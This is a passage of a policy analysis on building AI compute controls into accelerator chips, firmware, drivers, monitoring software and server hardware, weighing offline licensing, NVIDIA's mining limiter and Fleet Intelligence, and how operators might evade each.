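The case for putting controls in the die assumes that signals inside a chip are hard to reach, that a control built into the silicon is hard to remove, and that every chip made from the same mask (the stencil that prints the circuits) has the control. If all three assumptions are true, an operator cannot easily remove the control or buy a copy of that chip without it.

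Signals on the die are hard to reach. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and the ion-beam machines that can alter them are getting cheaper. However, the circuits are also getting smaller and lie under more layers of metal, which makes them harder to find. Rohlf thinks a state that can buy the devices in large quantities can usually carry out physical attacks. Firmware on the die is as hard to reach as other signals there, so this difficulty is no reason to make a control permanent.

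A control is hard to remove only if it is intertwined with the computation. A guarantee processor in one corner of the die gives an attacker a single target. Petrie and Aarne think that spreading the hardware through the accelerator might make it harder to disable, but would also make it harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest a separate block with a published design, which is easier to inspect. The off-switch design partly avoids this trade-off because an inspector who understands one block understands every other block of that type. Somebody would still have to check that every useful path on the chip passes through several blocks. Ma and Forzani assume that neither a hostile AI nor a person holding the chip can alter its circuits, so their simulations don't show how hard a control is to remove.

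Masks print circuits and read-only code into every chip. This gives the die an advantage over the circuit board, where somebody could divert some of the accelerators before the guarantee processor is installed. Fuses lack this advantage because the maker burns them chip by chip after printing the circuits, so a batch that left the factory with its fuses unburned would have no limit.

A control built into one company's chips does not apply to chips designed by other companies. Rohlf argues that unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the mechanism, an adversary will use the ones without it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now have their own chip projects. Enforcing a rule on the die would therefore require several designers to cooperate, although a few factories make most of the advanced chips.

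### Where the 3.7 to 7.9 years come from

Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so a die-level control can spread only as new chips replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They allow 1 to 4 years for changing the chip designs. This is a rough guess because NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules, though some sources say a major change takes three years from design to launch. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that replacing the old chips takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches.

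If the design work takes three years, the total is 5.7 to 6.9 years. Over the full range, if a manufacturer started in October 2026, its older chips would drop out of advanced AI development between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

Old chips mostly stay in use, so how long they matter depends on how fast the industry adds new ones. *Embedded Off-Switches* cites an estimate that the stock of NVIDIA computing power doubles every ten months. If that continues and every chip made after the launch has the control, unprotected chips would provide about 11 percent of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. If the stock doubled only every 20 months, they would still provide 20 percent after 3.9 years.

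If the total stock equalled ten million of the chips in the 289-day example, even 4 percent would equal 400,000 of them, enough for 40 such runs at once. An operator would have to gather the old chips in one place, and older chips use more electricity for the same work. But a government worried about one secret training run couldn't treat the problem as solved just because most chips had the control.

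Because controls built into the die take time to arrive, Petrie and Aarne also look at firmware and add-on parts. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030.

### When training methods change

A government that wanted to slow down chatbots could require every new chip to have a slower L2 cache, the large on-chip memory that a GPU's computing units share. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, making this cache eight times slower to respond cut speed by 80 percent in decode, the stage when a model writes its answer piece by piece. It had almost no effect on prefill, when the model reads the prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut prefill speed by 71 to 80 percent, depending on the method, and left decode almost unchanged. A permanent limit of either kind would be much less effective if developers moved to work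 that relied less on the restricted feature.

Meters can become outdated in the same way. A circuit that counts only floating-point operations would miss work done in whole-number arithmetic. A limit on traffic between chips would matter less if developers found ways to train with little communication. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size but think it is less likely to affect licensing. A count of clock cycles should last longer because every computation uses them, though it shows little about what the chip is doing.

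A fixed threshold would become outdated fastest. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every six months, they would grow about 170-fold in 3.7 years, the shortest time in which chips with the new circuit could replace the old ones.

Designers can avoid most of this by making only the lock permanent. The off-switch blocks contain neither a definition of training nor a threshold, so whoever signs the licences decides what is allowed and can change the rule without touching the chip. The weak point is then the private signing key. If somebody stole it, every chip with the matching public key in its wiring would accept forged licences, and the maker couldn't replace that public key. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips, although with keys in the wiring, each new batch key would mean changing a mask. If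 every copy of the private key were lost, the chips could never get another licence.

Buyers may not accept a chip that gives somebody else this much power over it. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. According to O'Gara and colleagues, worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use.

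### When the permanent code is wrong

The read-only code that a chip runs first is usually its root of trust. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* calls this code the hardware root of trust and describes it as immutable, which means that neither an attacker nor Apple can rewrite it.

In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed a flaw that lets someone with physical access bypass the start-up protections on Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips, and that no normal software update can fix, according to TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026). CERT/CC, which publishes notes on security flaws, describes an earlier unpatchable flaw in the start-up code of the A5 to A11 chips.

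If exploiting a flaw in a chip's read-only code requires physical access, most phone owners are protected because they aren't trying to break into their own phones. That requirement wouldn't protect a rule imposed on the operator of AI accelerators, who has physical access to the machines. Every accelerator with the same read-only code would have the same flaw.

The maker could correct the code in later chips, perhaps sooner than it could add a new feature, but replacing the faulty ones would still take years. O'Gara and colleagues see some benefit in this turnover, because attackers have to start again with each generation if the new chips fix the old flaws.

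Some makers have added a way to patch read-only code after manufacture. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the security of Arm Cortex-M microcontrollers (small processors for everyday devices), describes a line of NXP chips with this feature. Two flaws in it could give attackers privileged control of the chip. Somebody also has to decide which patches the chip will accept, a problem that permanent code was meant to avoid.

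Petrie's mix of block designs offers protection without patching. If a chip had 10,000 blocks split equally among four designs, an attacker who exploited a flaw in one design would still have to defeat the other 7,500. But if one design began to reject valid licences after a few years, a quarter of the blocks would stop, and the owner would have a useless chip that no update could repair.

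## Controls in chip firmware

Unlike a circuit, firmware can change after a chip leaves the factory, so a maker could in principle add a control to accelerators it sold years ago. This is the main advantage of firmware controls, but it also makes them depend on whoever holds the key that signs updates.

### The processors and the signatures

NVIDIA publishes little about the small processors that run its accelerators' firmware, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out what they do on the H100, partly by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The Foundation Security Processor checks code at start-up, and the GPU System Processor initialises the chip and manages its resources. Another core, SEC2, appears to produce the attestation reports, using an identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses at manufacture and that no other core can read.

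NVIDIA signs the code these processors run. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell chips start up. The Foundation Security Processor starts from read-only code when the power comes on, without help from the host CPU. The driver then gives it the location of a small signed program. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that program, which verifies and launches the main firmware on the GPU System Processor. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, has a longer sequence involving several processors, so NVIDIA would probably have to adapt and test a new control separately for older chips.

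Firmware already has the access needed to stop a chip, but on Ampere and earlier designs only code at the highest of three privilege levels can reach nearly everything on it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*.

The driver, which the operator installs, loads the H100's main firmware. The operator can't run its own firmware, but it can choose among the versions NVIDIA has signed. Rollback protection narrows that choice to versions at or above a stored minimum. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation (which makes the chip stop trusting a signing key).

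On Hopper and Blackwell, the Foundation Security Processor can change settings such as memory error correction, confidential computing and the NVLink configuration without new firmware, and store them for later start-ups. A chipmaker could make a regulator's limit another such setting, provided the chip accepted changes to it only with the regulator's signature.

### How an offline licence works

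The most developed proposal for a firmware control is offline licensing. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) tried to design the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key.

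1. The chip completes secure boot and looks in its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing.
2. The owner asks the regulator for a licence and gives the chip's identity. For a chip with no network connection, an email would do. In an alternative version, the chip issues a challenge, which is a request containing fresh random data, and the regulator signs that particular request.
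3. The regulator checks that the owner may use the chip and signs the licence.
4. The chip checks that the identity is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used, the allowance is plausible and the signature is valid.
5. The chip records the licence number in protected memory and adds the cycles to its allowance.
6. Each clock cycle reduces the allowance. At zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence. An owner who has stored several in advance would notice little interruption.

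Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, that lasts about 7.7 days. The 289-day training run on 10,000 chips would need 38 licences per chip, or 380,000 in total, which is a small load for a signing service. (The embedded off-switches would need far more.)

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. But a cycle counter doesn't measure calendar time, so an unused licence never expires. An owner could hoard licences and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. The challenge version makes hoarding harder, since nobody can get a licence for random data the chip hasn't generated yet. A licence that expired on a set date would need a clock that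 the owner couldn't turn back.

If the record of used licences is in ordinary flash memory, an owner could also restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Recording used licences in fuses would prevent this, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years, and a smuggled chip could keep working for that long. The challenge version needs no record of old licences, but the chip has to contact the regulator, through its owner, every time it starts.

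An owner might also interfere with the counter or with the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. How to protect the halting circuit depends on details of each chip that only its maker knows.

Companies already sell hardware that needs a signed or paid activation. Rohlf notes that Intel has tried products with functions that can be switched on or off remotely. Under the Intel On Demand programme, buyers of some Xeon server processors could pay to activate built-in accelerators for jobs such as encryption and compression. This is a useful precedent for administering licences but a weak one for securing them. Breaking Intel's lock only added a feature to a processor that already worked, whereas breaking an export licence would give the owner an entire accelerator that it couldn't legally buy.

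### A minimal design and a hardened one

Petrie's design uses processors already on the chip. CNAS proposes adding a hardened security module to every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, the chip had a current one.

| | Petrie's firmware design | CNAS's security module |
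|---|---|---|
| Development time | About 3 months for a prototype and 6 for a more robust version | 18 months to 4 years |
| Chips already sold | Can receive it as an update | Would need new hardware |
| Outdated firmware | The chip rejects it only after somebody raises the minimum version | The module stops the chip until the owner updates |
| Physical attacks | Relies on the protections the chip already has | Adds tamper evidence, then stronger protection in later generations |

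Firmware and hardware licensing can complement each other. CNAS recommends an early operating licence, delivered as a firmware update, for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Petrie wants both versions to accept the same licence file, so that a regulator could keep its approval process when better chips arrived. Deploying the firmware version first would also show whether a government can run a licensing service, before anyone has to rely on the hardware version.

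Neither design should slow the arithmetic much, since the chip only has to count cycles and occasionally verify a signature, but neither source reports measurements of the slowdown. In Petrie's design, a chip that is switched off loses the rest of its current licence. That would matter to operators who restart machines often, as Meta had to during the Llama 3 training run.

Firmware is also more prone to programming errors than a simple circuit. Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and to target the source code and the engineers' computers. One memory error that let an attacker run their own code could defeat the control on every chip of that type. Petrie therefore wants outside auditors and a bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers to report flaws privately. He doesn't want to leave the testing to the maker, which has reasons to spend little on it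 and to avoid disturbing its customers.

### How quick is quick deployment?

Petrie estimates that licensing firmware could reach both new and previously sold chips within 12 months, compared with 3.7 to 7.9 years for a new circuit. This seems technically plausible because NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler, since it wouldn't have to recognise what the chip is computing.

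The estimate is less convincing as a forecast of when the rule would take effect. NVIDIA would have to write and sign the update, because the H100 runs only NVIDIA's firmware. Most of the code is closed, so outsiders couldn't easily write it for NVIDIA. Petrie suggests that governments could offer chipmakers access to otherwise closed export markets in return for cooperating, and CNAS makes a similar proposal.

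The owner then has to install the update, but has little reason to accept one whose only effect is that working accelerators might stop working. For new chips, the maker can load the firmware in the factory and raise the minimum version before shipping, without changing the silicon. For chips already in use, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

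NVIDIA has already shown that a chip designer can push its customers into installing software they might not have chosen. It first planned its location-verification tool, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to install the tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool monitors chips but doesn't license them, and NVIDIA hasn't announced penalties for companies that don't comply.

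That pressure works on customers who expect to buy more chips or need support, but not on somebody who bought smuggled chips through a middleman. If owners installed the licensing firmware on 99 percent of a million accelerators, the other 10,000 would still be enough for the 289-day run. The owners who declined would disproportionately be the people the rule targets.

Older firmware is the other gap, because a chip accepts any signed version at or above its stored minimum. Suppose version 10 has no licence check, version 11 adds one, and version 12 fixes a flaw in it. A chip that has never updated still has a minimum of 10 or lower, so it can run version 10 indefinitely. An owner who installed version 11 and then heard about the flaw could stay on that version and exploit it. The fix helps only once the chip is running version 12 and its minimum has risen to 12. Petrie therefore wants attestation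 reports to include the stored minimum as well as the running version.

Even that evidence depends on the attestation key staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. An operator who could do the same on an accelerator might be able to falsely certify that it had installed an update.

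### When the signature check fails

Researchers have also used fault attacks, which physically disturb a chip, to get past signature checks on AMD's secure processor, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Designers can make such attacks harder by repeating the check and comparing the results, or by adding sensors that reset the chip if its voltage or clock leaves the normal range. Tamper-evident packaging helps where inspectors visit to check it. None of these measures is guaranteed to work, but each attack requires equipment and access to the individual chip, and Petrie thinks attackers would struggle to repeat one reliably on thousands of accelerators.

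A thief who obtained the regulator's private key could skip all of that work, because every chip running the licensing firmware would accept forged licences, just as the off-switch blocks would. Petrie again proposes requiring several signatures, here perhaps from two thirds of an approved group of regulators. If each of three regulators had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking its key in a given year, requiring two signatures would cut the yearly risk of forgery to about 0.03 percent.

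Losing the maker's firmware key would be worse. The regulators' public keys are stored inside the firmware, so whoever can sign firmware can replace them or delete the licence check. The thief would give the altered firmware a high version number to get past rollback protection. Stealing the key takes the same effort whether it is used on ten chips or a million. An attacker might not need to steal the key, since an employee could sign the altered firmware or hide a flaw in a genuine version.

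The maker could respond by revoking the key and issuing firmware signed with a new one. This works well if the chips' owners are the victims, because they want the repair, but an owner who is cheating won't install the revocation and may already be running firmware that ignores it. A security module like the one CNAS proposes could force the update, but only if the module didn't itself rely on the stolen key. If the firmware key were split between the maker and an independent body, stealing one share would not be enough to sign firmware, though emergency repairs would be slower.

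A government could also compel the use of a key, in which case nothing is stolen and every signature is valid. It could order the maker to sign firmware that exempts the country's own companies from the rule, or order the regulator to stop renewing another country's licences. With 7.7-day licences, renewal dates spread evenly and no spare licences stored, half of the affected chips would stop within four days and all within eight, without anyone sending them a command.

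Requiring several regulators to sign the licences makes it harder for one government to misuse them, but it also gives the regulators more ways to block them. If two of three regulators must sign, any two can shut down the fleet by refusing. The requirement also doesn't restrain the maker's government as long as the maker alone signs the firmware.

### Representative Foster's licence proposal

Licensing of this kind may soon come before the US Congress. Bill Foster, a Democratic Representative from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, first raised it publicly in May 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he wanted the Department of Commerce to write rules on tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Reuters described the start-up lock as more complex to build than tracking.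 The Chip Security Act, introduced later that month, covers location checks but not disabling diverted chips.

In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year. According to the news site Infobae, it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill has no text yet, and its effect depends on what "connecting" means. If a chip checked its licence only when it joined an outside network, an owner could avoid the check by keeping the data centre offline. Petrie's design doesn't have this gap, because an unlicensed chip won't compute even offline. The bill would also have to say whether it covers chips already sold. Covering only new chips would avoid the problem of owners who decline updates, but would leave existing chips outside the requirement.

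Industry objections so far mostly predate this plan or concern location tracking. The closest is NVIDIA's August 2025 post, which urged policymakers to drop the idea of kill switches and called them a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). Offline licensing fits that description only partly. The chip has no shutdown command for a hacker to send, and CNAS argues that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. But a hacker who disabled the licensing service for long enough would get the same result as with a kill switch, and foreign buyers worried about hidden access may not care much about the distinction.

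There is little precedent for judging how a government would use this power. Sharma (2026), in the opinion column *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case of a company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it remotely disabled chips already in use because of an export violation.

The reliability objection is easier to quantify. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, the 289-day run would stop about four extra times over its 380,000 renewals. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped far more often than that for other reasons, so isolated failures would hardly be noticeable. An outage of the licensing service is more serious because it affects every chip at once. Storing five spare licences on each chip would keep everything running for at least 38 days without the service. But a smuggled chip would also keep running for those 38 days. To make it stop within a week, a regulator would have to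 limit honest operators to a week's reserve as well.

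## Controls in drivers and software libraries

A licence check in firmware needs the chipmaker's signature, but any programmer can write one in ordinary software, and the server's administrator can install or remove it.

### Who can replace the code

Libraries and a driver sit between a training program and the accelerator. Libraries run with the permissions of whoever started the program. The best known is CUDA, NVIDIA's set of libraries and tools for general computing on its GPUs. When a program using PyTorch on an NVIDIA GPU needs to multiply two matrices, PyTorch calls a CUDA library, which picks a suitable kernel for that chip. The driver runs in the core of the operating system and has far more power over the machine. It gives the program a share of the accelerator's memory and a queue for sending it work.

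Drivers and software libraries could both enforce limits. A communication library such as NCCL needs the number of GPUs in a job to run, so it could block any job that uses more than 576. A driver could count running time and stop at a limit. Software at this level has good information about its own server and often about the whole job, more than most hardware components have.

The person who runs a machine can generally get around a control in its driver or software libraries. Any user can usually point a program at a different copy of a library. Replacing the driver takes an administrator's rights, which the owner of a server has. Some operating systems load only signed drivers, which protects the owner against intruders, but it does not bind the owner because the administrator can generally change that setting or approve other signers.

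In a cloud, the user and the administrator may be different people. If a customer only submits programs and the provider maintains the servers, a limit in the driver binds the customer about as well as one in the scheduler would. A customer who rents a whole server with full rights over it is its administrator until the rental ends.

A chipmaker can try to close this gap by making the chip check the driver, so that an altered driver doesn't give full performance. NVIDIA tried this on graphics cards in 2021.

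### The mining limiter

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than shops could stock them. Miners earn coins by doing large numbers of repetitive calculations, which GPUs do well. In February, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter meant to halve its mining speed without slowing games. NVIDIA later used the name Lite Hash Rate for cards with this restriction.

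NVIDIA told reporters that the RTX 3060's mining limiter was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The limiter relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, so altering any one of them should have made the handshake fail.

In March NVIDIA released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. It lacked part of the limiter's code. Notebookcheck reported that the card's mining speed rose from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million. NVIDIA said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

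Withdrawing the driver didn't help much, because copies were still easy to download. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because it was a genuine NVIDIA driver with a valid signature, and that the driver had no expiry date. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day. That would cover the card's $329 list price in about two months, though buyers at the time often paid more.

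The limiter still had some effect, because the driver ran on Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith noted that other checks also still worked, such as one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. However, PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the limiter almost irrelevant. Independent mining programs later got round the restriction too. According to TechPowerUp, demand finally fell because cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum switched, in September 2022, to a system that doesn't use mining.

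### How far this carries over to AI chips

On Smith's account, the chip and the firmware checked that the driver came from NVIDIA. The three-part handshake apparently failed because they did not also check that the driver would slow down mining, at least not in every configuration. Three components that all check for the same signature give little protection if the signing company makes a mistake. For real redundancy, the firmware would have to apply the limit itself, whatever the driver did.

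NVIDIA also had an advantage that a regulator would lack. Smith pointed out to a reader that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limiter, so before the mistake users had no unrestricted version to go back to. Data-centre GPUs already in use have had years of drivers without any governance control. A regulator who added a limit to the next driver would therefore start in roughly the position NVIDIA was in after its mistake, with unrestricted drivers already available, unless new firmware also made the chip reject them.

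The case is a poor guide for other reasons too. NVIDIA was trying to detect and slow only one type of calculation, which miners could try to disguise, whereas a licence covers all use. NVIDIA also had no relationship with most of the people who bought the cards. Someone with a single graphics card could keep an old driver indefinitely without losing anything they needed, while a company with 10,000 accelerators needs security fixes, support for new models and, probably, more accelerators. The March leak is not evidence of how strong the signatures were, because nobody had to forge one.

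This is a single case, so I wouldn't estimate a failure rate from it. But it shows that a company with a strong commercial reason to protect a limit, and full control over the code, can undo much of it within weeks through an ordinary release error.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's current data-centre software relies much more on the company's relationship with its customers. Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. When NVIDIA announced it in 2025, the company stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that it couldn't change a GPU's configuration or behaviour. NVIDIA also said in the same post that its GPUs contain no kill switches. The service became generally available in 2026, and on 30 November NVIDIA announced that foreign GPU-rental companies, or neoclouds, would have to use it.

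The tool works roughly like this, according to NVIDIA's technical description:

1. The operator installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each server.
2. The agent reads the power, temperature, utilisation and errors of the GPUs, along with the state of their links, and streams these readings to NVIDIA's cloud service.
3. On newer chips, the agent also asks each GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them using certificates that trace back to NVIDIA.
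4. An NVIDIA server compares the signed measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. This happens daily or on request.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can export them as a report, for example for an audit by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export rules.

So a report from Fleet Intelligence mixes evidence of very different quality.

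| Item in the report | What it rests on | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, utilisation | The agent and the operator's own server | The operator alters the readings before they leave the server |
| Genuine chip with approved firmware | A key held in the chip | Somebody extracts the key, or the approved firmware has a flaw |
| Number of chips | The servers where the operator installed the agent | The operator leaves some servers out |
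| Location | The chip's identity and the delay of its replies to NVIDIA's servers | A well-resourced operator makes the chip appear to be elsewhere |

An operator who completely rewrites the agent still can't make it forge the chip's signature, but can stop it from reporting. NVIDIA published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects. This is a sensible answer to worries about spying, but it means the arrangement depends on the operator choosing to run the agent. The signed data also doesn't identify the customer or what they were training.

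Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, but NVIDIA offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On a Hopper server, an auditor therefore has to rely on unsigned data from the agent for the GPU's identity as well as its temperature. Before the launch, TRT World reported that NVIDIA was looking at ways to bring location verification to Hopper and the still older Ampere chips.

### Who would notice a missing chip?

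Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, resells 500 of them to a smuggler and enrols the rest. Fleet Intelligence would report 9,500 genuine, healthy chips, all correctly signed. An auditor would find the gap only by comparing that list with the sales records, and would then have to rule out innocent explanations, such as chips being broken, in storage or not yet installed. The tool therefore makes an inventory check much easier but doesn't replace it. Continuous reporting helps because if a chip passed every day for six months and then stopped reporting, the auditor has a date to ask about.

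NVIDIA's count of over 100,000 enrolled GPUs predates the requirement, so it doesn't measure how many neoclouds have complied. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that no outsider has checked the number and that NVIDIA hasn't given a total for its installed chips, so nobody can calculate the share enrolled. The announcement also doesn't include a start date or a list of chip models.

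The obvious penalty for an operator that refuses would be losing access to new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Export approval is another incentive, since new BIS rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped to win approval.

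That seems like a strong incentive for honest resellers, but for dishonest ones it seems to last only until the chips arrive. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had blocked some inspections of shipments and that NVIDIA had then put it on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and was still investigating. A no-sale list blocks future orders but doesn't affect chips already delivered.

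Huang also told the senators that smuggled computers had leaked beyond NVIDIA's direct buyers, at "our customers' customers' customer". A requirement on neoclouds would miss a server that a distributor diverted before any neocloud received it. NVIDIA says it will keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery, which at least doesn't depend on software the customer runs.

### Signed records of a training run

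Fleet Intelligence attests to the chip's firmware. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on records of the job itself, so that a developer could show how it trained a model. Both use trusted execution environments. Petrie and Aarne outline EQTY Lab's approach, which makes a chain of signatures:

1. The server starts in the protected environment, and keys held in the CPU and GPU hardware sign a record of the software loaded at the start.
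2. The hardware keys also sign a session key, a temporary key for this one job.
3. Whenever the job loads more code or data, the session key signs a record of that too.
4. The developer gives an auditor the detailed logs, with all the software and data used. The auditor checks that they match the signed records and that the signatures lead back to real hardware keys.

If a developer claimed that a model had never been trained on a certain medical dataset, the auditor could look through everything the training job loaded. If the developer swapped a file afterwards, the new file wouldn't match the signed record. The job would also have to sign a fingerprint of the finished weights to link the record to a particular model.

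A company that guards its methods may not want to give an auditor every file. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to automate the check so that the auditor sees only the result. Developers could build their models through a programming interface that blocks forbidden jobs. Software could scan the code and usage data to work out what the job is doing. Or the developer could make a narrow claim, for instance that a run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the software would verify only that claim. If the job passes, the session key signs a certificate. The narrow claim looks easiest to check reliably, since the software doesn't have to analyse the whole program, but somebody has to decide beforehand which claims matter.

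None of these versions can stop an operator from running other software. If the operator of the 289-day run on 10,000 chips had perfect signed records for 60 percent of the time, the same chips could perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations during the other 116 days with ordinary software that signs nothing, and every record the auditor received would still be true. The records show only that certain work took place, so an auditor who wants to know that no other work took place needs an independent account of the chips' time.

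The offline licences described earlier could supply one. Before approving the next batch, an auditor could ask for records that account for most of the clock cycles in the last one. An operator that hid 40 percent of its computing would then have to explain a large gap in its records every week or so.

### When software is enough

Software controls are easiest to rely on when the operator wants to comply. A cloud company that has promised a customer not to train on its data, or a developer that expects to be asked about its training runs, has a reason to keep the agent running and the records complete. The software then mostly protects against mistakes and rogue employees, so it hardly matters that the owner can remove it. Petrie and Aarne think software in a trusted execution environment may also be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to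 defeat it.

Software is also the sensible place to try out a rule. A regulator could test a draft definition of "training run" with a few willing companies, measure how often it flags harmless jobs, and revise it the following week. Petrie and Aarne expect automated checks developed this way to carry over to dedicated hardware, if the hardware has access to the same information about the job.

Against an operator that wants to cheat, software controls help only when somebody else checks their output and can act if any is missing. A regulator could withhold the next licence, for example, or a chipmaker could compare enrolled GPUs with its sales. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne would use signed software records as a stopgap while better hardware is developed, backed up by tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts at evasion.

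## Controls on the board, in the server and in the network card

A technician can swap many of the parts around an accelerator. A regulator could therefore have a control added to a server already in use, on a device whose code the server's administrator can't replace. But the operator can unplug the device.

This layer covers the circuit board and everything that plugs into or clips onto it, except the accelerator and its memory. Each part below could house a guarantee processor or supply one with readings.

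| Part | What it can read | What it can block | How it could host a guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor on a supply cable | The current, which hints at the type of work | Nothing | A small processor beside the sensor |
| Add-in device in a PCIe slot | The accelerator's memory, if direct access is allowed | Nothing | A purpose-built processor on the device |
| Management controller | Power draw, temperature and the server's components | The whole server, by cutting its power | A replacement plug-in module |
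| Network card | Traffic with other servers, and the accelerator's memory | Traffic with other servers | New firmware or a replacement card |

### Sensors and add-in devices

A power sensor is the easiest part to add because it needs nothing from the chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution. Kimpson's current probe, clamped to a GPU's supply, is another example. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a similar project, whose planner switched to external sensors because an operator could falsify the readings from NVIDIA's management software.

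Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, from the radio astronomy institute ASTRON and other Dutch institutions, report that both the power sensors built into GPUs and leading external meters often lack accuracy and time resolution. A slow meter could miss the short dip in power that indicates a weight update.

An add-in device can get much closer to the computation. Petrie and Aarne note that each server tray in NVIDIA's Blackwell rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. NVIDIA also lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory without going through the host CPU. A guarantee processor in a spare slot could use this access to take snapshots of the memory and check claims about a model's architecture.

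Memory snapshots would have to be samples, because a device reading at 100 gigabytes per second would need 0.8 seconds to copy the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. In that time the chip can move 2.4 terabytes to and from memory, enough to replace the contents 30 times.

Confidential computing is another obstacle, because NVIDIA's current version blocks direct memory access by other companies' devices. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. Until it does, an operator would have to choose between using confidential computing to protect its customers' data and letting the guarantee processor read that data.

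### Management controllers

The baseboard management controller lets administrators monitor, restart and repair a server remotely, even when the main operating system has crashed. It has traditionally been a chip soldered to the motherboard. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is an industry standard that moves the management and security functions to a plug-in module, which an operator can swap without replacing the motherboard. NVIDIA's Blackwell rack uses a version that is 10 percent smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections.

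Petrie and Aarne consider this module one of the simpler places for a guarantee processor. It already has power readings, it might be able to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, and the accelerator's speed depends on it much less than on the network card. A controller that can cut the power could also enforce a licence, though cutting the power would stop every accelerator in the server at once.

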